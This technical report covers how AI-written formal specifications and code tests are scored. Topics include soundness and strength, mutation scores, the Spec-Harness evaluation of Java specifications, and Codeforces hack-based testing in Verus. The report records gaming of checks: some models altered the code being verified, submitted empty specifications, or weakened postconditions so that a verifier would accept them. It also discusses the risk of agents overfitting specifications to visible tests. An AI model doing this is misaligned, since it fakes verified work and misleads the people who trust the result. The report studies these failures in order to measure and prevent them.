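# Adversarial testing of AI systems that write specifications and code: how the tests are built and what their results show

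## What is tested, and the two ways a specification can be wrong

Adversarial testing of AI-written software means checking it against cases chosen because they are likely to expose an error, rather than because they are typical of use. The software tested may be a program or a formal specification, which is a precise statement in logical notation of what a program should do. Testing specifications is a newer practice than testing programs, and it matters more now that AI systems write specifications too.

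A *generator* is an AI system, nearly always a large language model, that turns a description in ordinary language into a program, a specification or both. Suppose the description is "return the largest number in a list". A specification for this task has two parts. The *precondition* fixes which inputs are valid: the list must have at least one entry, since an empty list has no largest number. The *postcondition* fixes which outputs are correct: the result must be at least as large as every entry, and it must itself be in the list. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a paper on self-play training through formal verification, contains this very specification as an example. For a list a with n entries and a result m, it amounts to:

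- precondition: n > 0
- postcondition: a[i] ≤ m for every position i, and a[i] = m for at least one position i

A *test* runs the program on one input and compares the output with the correct one. A *verifier* tries to prove, without running the program, that the program meets its specification for every valid input. Verus (for Rust), OpenJML (for Java) and Dafny (for its own language) are verifiers. The verifier translates the program and specification into logical formulas and passes them to a *solver*, a program that checks whether any values of the variables make a formula true. To prove a claim, the verifier gives the solver the claim's negation. If the solver shows that no values make the negation true, that result is a *proof* that the claim holds in every case. The solver may also run out of time or stop without an answer, which leaves the claim neither proved nor refuted.

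None of this checks whether the specification matches what the requester wanted. No algorithm can guarantee that match, as Lahiri (2024) pointed out in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, because the requester's intent exists only in informal language. When a generator writes the specification, someone has to check it against that intent by other means.

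### Intended and permitted behaviour

To make "the right one" exact, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, treat behaviour as a set of input-output pairs. Let R contain the pair (x, y) whenever x is a valid input for the task and y is a correct output for x. Let S contain (x, y) whenever x meets the written precondition and y meets the written postcondition for x. R is the intended behaviour and S is what the specification permits. Two properties then matter, under names kept from here on:

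- *Soundness* means that R ⊆ S: the specification permits everything that is correct.
- *Strength* means that S ⊆ R: the specification permits nothing else.

A specification with both properties has S = R. Most fall somewhat short, so both words also stand for a degree.

Nobody has a full copy of R. For most tasks it is too large to write out, and for some the task description does not fully determine it. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Python task about removing duplicates from a list. Given [1,2,3,2,4], the programmer wanted [1,3,4], with both copies of 2 removed, but the description could also mean that one copy of 2 stays. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading.

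Researchers therefore collect a sample of pairs they know to be correct and another of pairs they know to be wrong. The soundness score is the share of the correct pairs that the specification accepts, and the strength score is the share of the wrong pairs that it rejects.

### The maximum of a list, scored

For the list task, [5,3,7] → 7 and [7,7] → 7 are correct input-output pairs, while [5,3,7] → 8, [5,3,7] → 5 and [7,7] → 0 are wrong. Below are the results of testing four candidate postconditions on these pairs.

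| Postcondition | [5,3,7] → 7 (correct) | [7,7] → 7 (correct) | [5,3,7] → 8 (wrong) | [5,3,7] → 5 (wrong) | [7,7] → 0 (wrong) | Soundness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "true" | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | 2/2 | 0/3 |
| "at least every element" | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| "in the list and at least every element" | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | 2/2 | 3/3 |
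| "in the list and strictly above every other entry" | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | 1/2 | 3/3 |

The postcondition "true" places no condition on the result, so any output satisfies it. Requiring the result to be "at least every element" is an easier mistake to make, but a program that always returns the largest integer the machine can store satisfies that condition. Lahiri found the same mistake in a published collection of Dafny specifications, in specifications that human reviewers had labelled strong. One task was to find the maximum difference between any two elements of a list, but its specification required only that the result be no smaller than any such difference. Another task was to find the elements that two arrays have in common. Its specification required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, but did not require the result to include every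 common element, so it accepted [4] alone for arrays that share 4 and 5.

The postcondition "strictly above every other entry" is instead too strong. In the list [7,7], neither 7 is strictly above the other, so the postcondition permits no output for a valid input. No program can meet this specification, so even a correct program will fail verification.

Both scores are needed because a useless postcondition can be perfect on either one. "True", which accepts every output, has perfect soundness, while "false", which accepts none, would score 0/2 for soundness and 3/3 for strength. A generator trained on only one of the scores would therefore do best by writing one of these two postconditions. Averaging the scores does not help much, because the average does not show which way a postcondition is wrong. "At least every element" averages 0.83 and needs tightening, while "strictly above every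 other entry" averages 0.75 and needs loosening.

Preconditions can also be too weak or too strong. Without the requirement n > 0, the empty list counts as valid, and again no program can meet the specification, because no result can be in an empty list. A precondition that requires exactly one entry excludes lists that should be allowed, such as [5,3,7]. It also lets a program that simply returns the first entry pass verification, because the verifier checks only lists with one entry.

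### Mutants, or where the wrong cases come from

The three wrong pairs in the example come from deliberately altering a correct program or its output. The altered program or output is called a *mutant*. An ordinary program for the task starts with the first entry and goes through the rest, replacing the value it holds whenever it reaches a larger one. If the loop stops one entry early, [5,3,7] gives 5. If the program starts from 0 and skips the loop, [7,7] gives 0. Adding 1 to the correct output for [5,3,7] changes it from 7 to 8.

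Mutants were first used to judge tests. The founding paper is usually taken to be DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward's *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), which described a "coupling effect", in which tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) set out the procedure. It starts with a program, a set of test inputs and a collection of mutants, which are programs close to the original. The original must give the right output on every test input, and each mutant must either compute the same function as the original or give a different output on at least one test input. A mutant that gives a different output is "killed". A mutant that survives suggests that the tests have a gap, unless the change made no difference to what the program computes. In the list program, replacing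 "larger" by "at least as large" produces such a harmless mutant, and for most programming languages no algorithm can identify all the harmless ones.

The method also assumes that a wrong program is at least close to a right one, which is called the competent programmer hypothesis. Budd and colleagues investigated whether this hypothesis and the coupling effect hold. They studied decision tables, which are simple programs that map combinations of yes-or-no conditions to actions. They proved that tests which kill every one-entry mutant of a table also single out the correct program, provided, among other things, that every rule has its own distinct set of actions. The result does not hold without that requirement. They gave an example of two tables that behave the same on eight test inputs but differently on a ninth, even though the eight inputs kill all the mutants of one of the tables.

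When a specification is being tested, it takes the place of the tests, and a strong one should reject what the mutants produce. Endres and colleagues scored a postcondition by the share of mutant programs whose output violates it on at least one test. They had a language model write the mutants as plausible but wrong attempts at the task, because they held that swapping one operator at a time does not resemble the bugs people write. Lahiri altered the outputs directly instead of using mutant programs, by flipping a yes to a no, shifting an integer by up to 10 or dropping an element from an array, with at most five altered outputs per test. That is simpler, but the choice of alterations affects the score. In the list example, "at least every element" would have scored 0/3 for strength if all three wrong outputs had been too large, and 3/3 if they had all been too small.

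Mutation can also measure how well the sample pairs themselves detect errors. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started from generated specifications that Verus had proved equivalent to a reference specification, which a benchmark supplies as the right answer. It then made 943 altered versions, each of which Verus had confirmed to be tighter or looser than the original. Correct pairs exposed 391 of the 394 preconditions that had become too narrow. Even a large supply of correct pairs exposed none of the 415 postconditions that had become too loose, as expected from the definitions, while wrong-output pairs exposed 334 of them.

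The samples exposed none of the 72 postconditions that had become too tight. Wang and colleagues obtained the correct pairs by running one reference program, and they kept a tightened postcondition only if the existing implementation still satisfied it. If the list task instead asked for the position of a largest entry, both positions would be right for [7,7]. A specification that wrongly forbids the second position would still appear correct if the first were the only recorded answer. A fair soundness score therefore requires tests with more than one right answer wherever the task allows it.

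### One vocabulary against another

The literature has no agreed names for soundness and strength, and some of the names clash outright. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, a benchmark of contest problems in Rust, call a specification sound if every correct program satisfies it and complete if no incorrect program does. Agarwal and colleagues, who also work with contest problems in Rust and test specifications with competitors' attacks, use the same two words the other way round. Lahiri speaks of correctness and completeness, and so do Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, where a solver scores Java specifications. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, side with Xie and colleagues. For postconditions, the terms line up like this:

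| Source | Accepting correct outputs | Rejecting wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Usage from here on | soundness | strength |
| Endres and colleagues | correctness | completeness |
| Lahiri | correctness (or soundness) | completeness |
| Misu and colleagues | correctness | completeness |
| Richter and Wehrheim | soundness | completeness |
| Xie and colleagues (VeriContest) | soundness | completeness |
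| Agarwal and colleagues (Verus-SpecGym) | completeness | soundness |
| Wang and colleagues (VerusEval) | completeness | soundness |

In logic, a method is sound if its positive results can be trusted. The two definitions of "sound" clash because they treat different results as positive. Richter and Wehrheim treat an alarm as the positive result, so a specification is sound if every violation points to a real bug. Agarwal and colleagues treat an acceptance as the positive result, so a specification is sound if everything it accepts is correct.

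Agarwal and colleagues say that a precondition that excludes valid inputs makes the specification incomplete, while Wang and colleagues say it makes the specification unsound, although the two groups agree about postconditions. Agarwal and colleagues compare the inputs that two preconditions admit. Wang and colleagues use the classical ordering of contracts, in which a specification that promises something about fewer inputs is weaker. The one-entry precondition shows that both views have merit, because it rejects valid lists and also lets a bad program through. In this report, rejecting a valid input is a loss of soundness, and admitting an invalid one is a loss of strength.

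In a third sense, "sound" describes a verifier that never accepts a false claim. Richter and Wehrheim state this formally as a guarantee that if the verifier returns "correct" for a program and a specification, the program is correct with respect to that specification. This does not guarantee that the specification is any good. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the same list task. Its postcondition permits any non-negative result, and its program returns 0. The verifier correctly accepts the program, even though 0 is not the maximum of [5,3,7]. On the five pairs used above, that postcondition would score 2/2 for soundness and 0/3 for strength, the same as "true". If the task allows negative numbers, the postcondition is also unsound, because it rejects −3 as the maximum of [−3,−5]. The two correct pairs in the sample don't reveal this because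 they contain only positive numbers.

### Tests of code err in the same two directions

A checker is anything that passes or fails an output, and it can be wrong in two ways. *False acceptance* is passing a wrong output, and *false rejection* is failing a correct one. A weak specification leads to false acceptance, and an unsound one leads to false rejection. Tests of ordinary code can make both kinds of error, even when there is no formal specification.

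False acceptance is the familiar case. If the only tests for the list task are [5,3,7] and [7,7], a program that returns the last entry passes. False rejection can happen when the test itself is wrong, and it is easier to overlook because a correct program seems like it should pass any test. Lahiri found specifications that failed their checks because someone had miscopied the test data and recorded the cube of 5 as 25. A test may also accept only one of several right answers, or require a detail that isn't in the task. OpenAI audited a benchmark of software-repair tasks and found some tests strict enough to reject working code and others too weak to catch incomplete fixes.

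*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark built on programming competitions, treats a test suite as a classifier and measures both the share of correct programs the suite passes and the share of incorrect programs it fails. A suite can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. According to *CodeContests-O* (2026), which presents a rival collection of tests, the HardTests suite rejects 89.17% of incorrect programs but accepts only 68.06% of correct ones. Its false acceptance rate is therefore about 11%, and its false rejection rate about 32%.

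A program has to pass every test, so an extra test can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. Adding tests therefore cannot raise false acceptance or lower false rejection. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the mean false acceptance rate from 8.27% to 2.11%. On 134 of the 257 problems that received generated tests, they also rejected some programs that had been labelled correct. Some of these rejections were correct. On one problem, the new tests rejected 26 wrong programs and three that had been labelled correct, and manual inspection showed that the labels needed correcting. The inspection was necessary because the pass rate drops by the same amount whether the test or the label is wrong.

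### What a test, a solver's verdict and a proof establish

A passing test shows only that the program produced an output the tester counts as right for one input. Many well-chosen tests make a hidden error less likely, but they can't rule out errors on inputs that nobody tried.

Lahiri's method tests a specification on single cases without running a program. The tool replaces the body of the program with statements that fix one input and one output, and Dafny then uses a solver to check whether the postcondition holds for that pair. The method needs a solver because specifications often contain phrases such as "for every number" that a computer cannot simply execute. Even one case can be hard to check, since showing that 97 is prime means ruling out every candidate divisor up to 96.

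A failed proof may therefore mean that the specification rejects the pair or only that the solver did not find a proof. Lahiri counted a failure as a rejection if the same specification had passed on all the correct outputs, conjecturing that two proofs that differ in a single value should need much the same reasoning. Misu and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which OpenJML must prove either that the specification accepts the pair or that it rejects it. If OpenJML proves neither within 300 seconds, the check is *undecided* and does not count in the score.

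A proof for all inputs covers every valid input, which no number of tests can do. But it only shows that the program meets the written specification, so it is only as good as that specification. Proofs can also relate one specification to another, and Wang and colleagues used them to see how far sample pairs can be trusted. Among generated specifications that had come with a verified program, 4,749 gave the right verdict on every sample pair available. Verus proved 3,000 of them (63.2%) equivalent to the reference specification. It did not complete the proof for the other 1,749, which may mean that they differ from the reference or only that Verus could not find a proof.

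## Java specifications scored with a solver

Misu and colleagues built Spec-Harness after examining what a verifier accepts. They worked with the Java Modeling Language (JML), in which preconditions and postconditions are written as annotations above a method (Java's term for a function). The generator receives a finished method and writes a specification for it, so the intended behaviour R is what the method does.

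The study combined six language models with 11 prompts from three published approaches (SpecGen, AutoSpec and FormalBench). It also ran Houdini and Daikon, two older tools that use no language model. The Java methods came from two benchmarks, 120 from SpecGenBench and 662 from FormalBench. OpenJML accepted 14,936 of the resulting specifications. Of these, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition, including 1,888 with no JML at all. In 840 (5.6%), the model had altered the code, usually inside the method body, so OpenJML had verified a different program. The two groups overlap and together make up 25.7% of the accepted specifications. In the worst combination, one AutoSpec prompt with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, all 255 outputs that OpenJML accepted for FormalBench were bare methods with no JML.

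Better prompts did not solve this problem. Misu and colleagues ran an automatic prompt optimiser that used OpenJML's error messages as feedback. It raised the weakest prompt's pass rate on SpecGenBench from 39.8% to 46.6%, which only matched the best prompt written by hand. Optimising only for acceptance also does not favour strong specifications over empty ones.

### The older mutation score

Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, had already tried to measure strength. Their benchmark, FormalBench, comes with a *completeness rate*. A tool called Major makes mutants of the method by inserting small faults, and OpenJML then tries to verify each mutant against the specification:

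completeness rate = mutants that OpenJML does not verify / all mutants

A specification that captures everything the method does should make verification fail on every faulty version. Misu and colleagues tested this on changeCase, a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model had written this specification for it:

- precondition: 'A' ≤ c ≤ 'z'
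- postcondition: if 'a' ≤ c ≤ 'z', then 'A' ≤ result ≤ 'Z'

OpenJML accepts it, but both parts are wrong. The precondition is too strong, because it excludes characters such as '+' that the method handles correctly. The postcondition is too weak. It permits 'Q' as the result for 'b', and for 'B' it permits any result whatever. Major produced 33 mutants of changeCase, which gave these rates:

| Specification | Completeness rate | Mutants counted as detected |
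|---|---|---|
| Empty (postcondition "true") | 0.09 | 3 of 33 |
| As the model wrote it | 0.36 | 12 of 33 |
| The same without its precondition | 0.39 | 13 of 33 |
| Exact postcondition for every branch | 0.94 | 31 of 33 |

The specifications are ranked in a sensible order, but the scores at both ends of the scale are inaccurate. The empty specification permits every output, so it should score 0. It scores 0.09 because the rate counts any outcome other than a successful proof as a detection, including a timeout. Here OpenJML could not prove a range check in the mutated code, which has nothing to do with the specification. The same kind of failure accounts for the rise from 0.36 to 0.39, so removing the bad precondition, a real repair, did not itself raise the score.

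The exact postcondition scores below 1.0 because two of the 33 mutants are harmless. No specification can reject these *equivalent* mutants without also rejecting the original method. Le-Cong and colleagues filter out such mutants automatically, and when they inspected 232 of the remaining mutants by hand, they found only three equivalent ones. That is a small error in an average over many methods, but it matters more when a generator is working on one method, because a score of 0.94 doesn't show whether anything is left to repair.

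Even without these distortions, a single number would be a poor guide. The changeCase specification needs a looser precondition and a tighter postcondition, but neither problem can be identified from its score of 0.36. If an attempted repair makes the postcondition wrong, the original method no longer verifies and the rate is undefined. Because the rate is computed only for accepted specifications, an average can also rest on very few of them. Le-Cong and colleagues report a completeness rate of 100% for the model CodeLlama-34B, but its pass rate is 0.1%, or about one specification across 700 programs.

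The rate ranks specifications well. Le-Cong and colleagues had annotators label 20 specifications, and the rate averaged 0.91 for the eight judged complete and 0.77 for the other twelve. Misu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the rate and human ratings of completeness on 55 specifications, compared with 0.45 for their own strength score. But they also found that only 27% of detections came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant. Timeouts made up 32%, and other verification failures in the mutated code made up 40%.

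### What happens when the pass rate rises

Wang and Sun (2026), in *KBSPEC*, used the completeness rate to evaluate KBSpec, a generator that retrieves documentation and past successful repairs from a growing knowledge base. Using GPT-5.2, KBSpec produced specifications that OpenJML accepted for 73.96% of 699 FormalBench methods, against 41.63% for SpecGen. But KBSpec's accepted specifications had a lower mean completeness rate, 52.06% against SpecGen's 64.04%.

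A mean over accepted specifications favours a generator that succeeds only on easy methods, so Wang and Sun added a second mean that counts every method without an accepted specification as zero. KBSpec leads on that measure, 38.51% to 26.66%. They conclude that the extra acceptances come from broader coverage, not from trivially weak specifications.

Their distribution of scores supports this only in part. KBSpec had 517 accepted specifications and SpecGen 291, but KBSpec had just 20 more than SpecGen with a rate of at least 0.75, and 98 more with a rate below 0.25. This is partly because, with GPT-5.2, 51.2% of the repairs KBSpec had stored dropped or relaxed a postcondition that OpenJML could not prove. The second mean does not penalise this, since a weak specification still adds more than a missing one. Even an empty specification can add something, as the 0.09 for changeCase shows.

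### From altered programs to altered outputs

Spec-Harness uses wrong outputs instead of mutants of the method, an approach that goes back to Endres and colleagues and Lahiri. Endres and colleagues counted a postcondition as correct only if the reference program's output satisfied it on every test input. To measure strength, they kept only wrong programs whose output differed from the reference program's on at least one test, which ruled out equivalent mutants.

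The score depended on where the wrong programs came from. Some were failed attempts at the task by GPT-3.5, and others were written by the same model when it was asked to include an error. The deliberate errors were easier to catch. For one set of GPT-4 postconditions, the mean score was 0.52 on all the wrong programs but only 0.40 on the failed attempts alone.

Lahiri, who altered the outputs instead, also considered a stricter check, in which the solver must prove that the postcondition allows only the recorded output. That check is pass or fail, so a nearly exact postcondition fails just as an empty one does. It also fails a correct specification when a task has several right answers. For example, if the task is to find the elements that two arrays share, both [4,5] and [5,4] may be acceptable. With altered outputs, the weak specification for that task scored 0.6 instead of failing.

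### How Spec-Harness decides a check

Like Lahiri's tool, Spec-Harness replaces the method's body with statements that fix a recorded input i and an output o. OpenJML then receives two claims in parallel:

1. The specification holds for this input and output.
2. The specification does not hold for this input and output.

A proof of the first claim counts as acceptance, and a proof of the second counts as rejection. If OpenJML proves neither, the check is undecided and does not count toward the score. The second claim replaces Lahiri's conjecture about failed proofs, but this leaves some checks undecided.

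For a postcondition, the claim is not simply that post(i, o) holds. A JML postcondition only applies to inputs that the precondition admits, so Spec-Harness checks the guarded form

G(i, o): pre(i) ⇒ post(i, o)

Without the guard, a correct postcondition would lose marks on inputs that the specification never covered. The guard also prevents a specification from gaining strength by excluding difficult inputs. The negation of G(i, o) is "pre(i) and not post(i, o)", so a wrong output counts as rejected only if the input satisfies the precondition and the output violates the postcondition.

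Let T be the recorded correct pairs, T′ the same inputs with altered outputs, V the valid inputs and F the inputs on which the method fails. D(...) keeps only the checks that OpenJML decided. The four scores are:

- postcondition soundness = |{(i, o) ∈ D(T) : G(i, o) proved}| / |D(T)|
- postcondition strength = |{(i, o′) ∈ D(T′) : ¬G(i, o′) proved}| / |D(T′)|
- precondition soundness = |{i ∈ D(V) : pre(i) proved}| / |D(V)|
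- precondition strength = |{i ∈ D(F) : ¬pre(i) proved}| / |D(F)|

Misu and colleagues call them post-correctness, post-completeness, pre-correctness and pre-completeness. A specification with no postcondition, or with altered code, scores 0 on all four.

A small calculation for changeCase shows what the separation achieves. Three correct pairs are 'b' → 'B', 'B' → 'b' and '+' → '+'. Replacing each output with the next character gives the wrong outputs 'C', 'c' and ','. Because changeCase never fails on a character, there is no precondition strength to compute.

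| Specification | Postcondition soundness | Postcondition strength | Precondition soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 3/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 |
| Precondition removed | 3/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| Exact postcondition, old precondition | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both repairs | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

The first row already shows both faults and the direction of each repair. Removing the precondition now raises the score it should. In the third row, the exact postcondition still misses one wrong output because the old precondition excludes '+', so the specification sets no requirement for that case.

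### Where the test pairs came from

SpecGenBench supplies between 4 and 34 example pairs per method, and FormalBench only two or three. Misu and colleagues generated more pairs. They took candidate inputs from EvoSuite (an automatic test generator for Java), boundary values of each parameter, and a search that kept an input if it exposed a new mutant of the method. They ran the original method on each candidate and recorded a correct pair if it returned normally. Inputs that caused an exception or timeout became candidates for the set of invalid inputs.

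This labelling assumes that a method fails whenever its input is invalid, but many methods do not. For example, a method meant only for positive numbers may return a meaningless result for a negative one, and the procedure would record that result as correct behaviour. The scores therefore measure agreement with the code, including its errors. Precondition strength is undefined for 55 methods in SpecGenBench and 146 in FormalBench because no input made them fail.

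The researchers ranked at least 100 pairs per method by how many new branches and new mutants each pair covered. From these they selected two lists with no pair in common, one for evaluation and one for feedback to generators. The first five evaluation pairs cover about 98% of the branches on both benchmarks and expose about 89% of Major's mutants. The benchmarks' own examples expose 81.3% of the mutants on SpecGenBench and 76.9% on FormalBench.

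The wrong outputs are made by altering each correct output in up to five ways. For an integer, they include the values one and two above and below it, and zero. For the list [5,3,7], where the correct output is the maximum, 7, the wrong outputs are 5, 6, 8, 9 and 0. The postcondition "at least every element" rejects 5, 6 and 0 but permits 8 and 9, so its strength is 3/5. A one-sided bound can't reject all the wrong outputs because some are too high and others too low.

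### What the accepted specifications were worth

Misu and colleagues counted a specification as good on a measure if it scored at least 0.75. Of 14,934 accepted specifications (excluding two for a method whose output they could not parse), 65.2% reached that level for postcondition soundness, 40.1% for postcondition strength, and 35.6% for both. A quarter of the specifications scored 0 automatically, and a little under half of the rest reached 0.75 on both measures. Low strength was more common than low soundness, and 18.9% of the accepted specifications had perfect postcondition soundness but a strength below 0.25.

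Houdini's results are the clearest case against judging specifications by whether a verifier accepts them. Houdini starts from a large set of template annotations and deletes those that the verifier refutes. It had the highest pass rates, 94.2% on SpecGenBench and 66.9% on FormalBench. But a verifier treats preconditions as assumptions and never refutes them, so contradictory ones accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, which means the specification holds for any program. Houdini reached 0.75 on the two postcondition scores together for 2% of the SpecGenBench methods and almost none of the FormalBench methods.

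Precondition strength alone would not have revealed this problem, because a precondition that excludes every input also excludes the invalid ones. Houdini scored at least 0.75 on strength for nearly half of the methods that had invalid inputs. The problem showed up in precondition soundness, where only 8% and 5% of methods reached 0.75.

The 35.6% covers every accepted output from 11 prompts and six models, some of them old and weak, and includes many zeros from a prompt that often returns bare methods. It is therefore not an estimate of a current generator's success rate. The drop also appears within single approaches. SpecGen's best configuration passed verification on 68% of SpecGenBench but reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores for only 44%. On FormalBench the figures were 37% and 11%.

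### Scores as feedback to coding agents

Because each score indicates what to repair, Misu and colleagues gave the scores to coding agents, which can run tools and revise their work. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and tested both Codex and their own agent, VeriAct, with GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had ten tool calls per task and access to OpenJML. In one condition, the agents could also run Spec-Harness on the feedback pairs and were told to submit once both postcondition scores reached 0.75. Final scores came from the evaluation pairs. The table gives the share of 120 tasks on each benchmark, first without Spec-Harness and then with it. Specifications counted in the last column also had to pass verification.

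| Benchmark | Agent | Passed verification | At least 0.75 on both postcondition scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGenBench | Claude Code | 86% → 74% | 52% → 62% |
| SpecGenBench | Codex | 88% → 88% | 60% → 75% |
| SpecGenBench | VeriAct | 90% → 88% | 57% → 63% |
| FormalBench sample | Claude Code | 68% → 45% | 23% → 28% |
| FormalBench sample | Codex | 74% → 69% | 25% → 41% |
| FormalBench sample | VeriAct | 87% → 68% | 25% → 28% |

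With feedback, the share of good specifications rose in all six comparisons, but the pass rate fell in five, so the feedback would have looked harmful if judged by pass rate alone. Stronger postconditions are harder to prove, and Claude Code submitted 37 specifications that met the target on the feedback pairs but did not pass verification.

The gains are statistically significant for Codex on both benchmarks and for Claude Code on SpecGenBench. The other three gains are between three and six points, and each agent ran only once per task. Misu and colleagues attribute the benefit to the scores themselves, since Codex, a general-purpose agent, gained more than VeriAct, the agent they had built around Spec-Harness. The two agents used the same model but gained very different amounts, which suggests that the agent matters too.

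An agent that gets feedback from tests may fit its specification to those tests. Swamy and Lahiri (2026) discuss this risk in a related setting in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*. Their agents wrote small programs that call a verified algorithm on a concrete input, then had to prove the expected result from the algorithm's specification. The tests revealed notable gaps in the specifications of eight of 52 textbook algorithms. For example, the specification for inserting into a hash table did not define when an insertion could fail, so an implementation that always reported failure would have satisfied it.

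Swamy and Lahiri warn that an agent could write a sorting specification that covers only three-element lists because the test uses a three-element list. They had not seen this happen, but they suggest hiding the tests from the agents that write the specifications. Spec-Harness partly does this, since the agents received only four numbers from the feedback pairs and never saw the evaluation pairs.

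Daikon infers specifications from recorded runs and can fit them too closely to those runs. For the absolute value function, its typical postcondition covered only three inputs from the runs and limited the result to the outputs recorded for them. The postcondition holds trivially on any other input, so its soundness stays perfect. Measuring postcondition strength on separate evaluation pairs reveals the overfitting.

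### How far to trust the scores

To check whether five pairs per method was too small a sample, Misu and colleagues scored 360 specifications with twelve pairs and compared the results. The share of specifications reaching a given level changed by about two percentage points on average and by 5.6 at most. They therefore treat differences of up to about six points as too small to interpret, including the three agent gains that were not significant. Five pairs produce much the same results as twelve from the same ranked list, but the comparison can't show whether both miss the same behaviour.

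The 0.75 threshold is also lenient on soundness. With five decided checks, a specification can reject one correct output and still count as good. Undecided checks are left out of the score, so a specification with one accepted pair and four undecided ones has a soundness score of 1.0. The paper doesn't report the overall share of undecided checks, which makes rates based on these scores harder to interpret.

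Two doctoral students with long experience of Java rated 100 accepted specifications without seeing the scores. They agreed well with each other, and their joint ratings agreed fairly well with the two precondition scores (a kappa of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their judgement of whether a specification was adequate overall matched the combined postcondition measure in 67 of the 100 cases. That is modest agreement, since random yes-or-no answers would match about half the time. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Lahiri writes that automated metrics can evaluate specifications "at or above expert level", but also lists such metrics among the open challenges. The 67% agreement is hard to reconcile with the first claim, at least for this measure.

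Most of the disagreements came from preconditions that exclude valid inputs. The combined measure leaves out precondition soundness, and the guard makes the postcondition hold trivially on excluded inputs. If a precondition excludes one valid input in five and the postcondition is otherwise exact, soundness is 1.0 and strength is 0.8, so the specification counts as good. The 35.6% therefore includes some specifications that a careful reader would reject.

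Two other errors make scores too low rather than too high. OpenJML's arithmetic, as configured, ignores overflow and rounding, and the replacement for the method body can't express in-place changes to an array. Adding a minimum for precondition soundness would deal with the main cause of disagreement, and Spec-Harness already computes the number needed.

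## Rust specifications tested with competitors' attacks

Spec-Harness measures how well a specification agrees with finished code. Verus-SpecBench, a benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues that appeared in May 2026, starts from the task description instead. It has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. In each task, an AI agent reads a contest problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. The agent works in an environment called Verus-SpecGym, where it can run Verus, read the documentation and check its drafts. The benchmark has no reference specifications, so it avoids the errors they can contain.

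The test cases come from the contests' official tests and from *hacks*. In a hack, one competitor submits an input designed to break another's program that has already passed the official tests. Codeforces checks that the input obeys the rules of the problem, runs the program on it and judges the output, so both successful and failed hacks produce labelled test data.

### Following one hack

Problem 1051B gives two whole numbers, l and r, whose difference is odd. The task is to split all the numbers from l to r into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor above 1. One hack used l = 3 and r = 6. The target program paired 4 with 5 and 3 with 6, but 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3.

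The input obeys the rules, so it belongs to the *valid inputs*, which a precondition must accept. The output is wrong because 3 and 6 share the factor 3, so the input and output together belong to the *wrong outputs*, which a postcondition must reject. If r had been 5, the difference would have been even and the input would have belonged to the *invalid inputs*, which a precondition must reject. If the program had paired 3 with 4 and 5 with 6, the hack would have failed, and the input and output would have belonged to the *correct outputs*, which a postcondition must accept.

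GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that this hack exposes as too weak. Its postcondition required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even. Every correct answer meets that condition, but so does the incorrect pair 3 and 6.

Failed hacks are useful too, because they record correct answers from many different programs. This matters for the 92 of the 581 tasks in which some input has more than one correct answer. These tasks also seem harder to specify, since GPT-5.3-Codex failed on 48 of them (52%), compared with 197 of the other 489 (40%).

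The official tests contain only valid inputs and correct outputs, so nearly all the cases that a specification must reject come from hacks.

### Preparing the test data

Codeforces stores its tests as text, but a Verus specification needs typed values such as integers and sequences. For each problem, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a parser R that turns the text into values and a printer P that turns the values back into text. Agarwal and colleagues accepted the parser only if P(R(t)) = t for every test t that they kept. This check catches a parser that drops part of an input or gives two different inputs the same values. It would miss a parser that swapped two values if the printer swapped them back, although an agent could notice the swap in the sample cases.

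Some invalid inputs are also useless for testing a precondition. Problem 1027C asks for four sticks that form a rectangle and guarantees that they exist. An input with the word "hello" in place of a number fails before any precondition is checked, so the researchers removed such cases. They kept inputs such as a stick of length −1, or a list of sticks with no two the same length.

Every task has between 5 and 200 cases in each of the four groups. The average task has 80 valid inputs, 78 correct outputs, 55 wrong outputs and 21 invalid inputs. Problems with too few hacks were excluded, as were those that use floating-point numbers, which Verus did not support.

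The agent sees three sample cases, all of which its specification must accept. It never sees an invalid input or a wrong output, and most of the other cases are hidden too. An agent that wrote "true" for both parts would therefore pass every sample. The agent has to rely on the problem statement to learn what its specification should reject.

### Solver first, then execution

As in Spec-Harness, the evaluator first uses the verifier to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the case. If neither proof succeeds, Verus-SpecGym still gets a true or false result by compiling the specification into ordinary Rust code and running it on the case.

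Verus already had a feature, exec_spec, that compiles some specifications. It turns a statement about every number in a range into a loop, so "no number from 2 to 96 divides 97" becomes a loop over 95 candidates. Agarwal and colleagues extended the feature to cover sets, maps and statements about several variables at once. They also added a version that skips the proof that the compiled code matches the specification, because that proof can fail even when the code is good enough for testing. Code compiled without the proof can still fail to give an answer because of an arithmetic overflow or an endless loop, and the test case then does not count as passed.

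For the two strongest models, execution settled a large share of the postcondition cases. The solver could settle more of the precondition cases alone, because many preconditions only check ranges and lengths.

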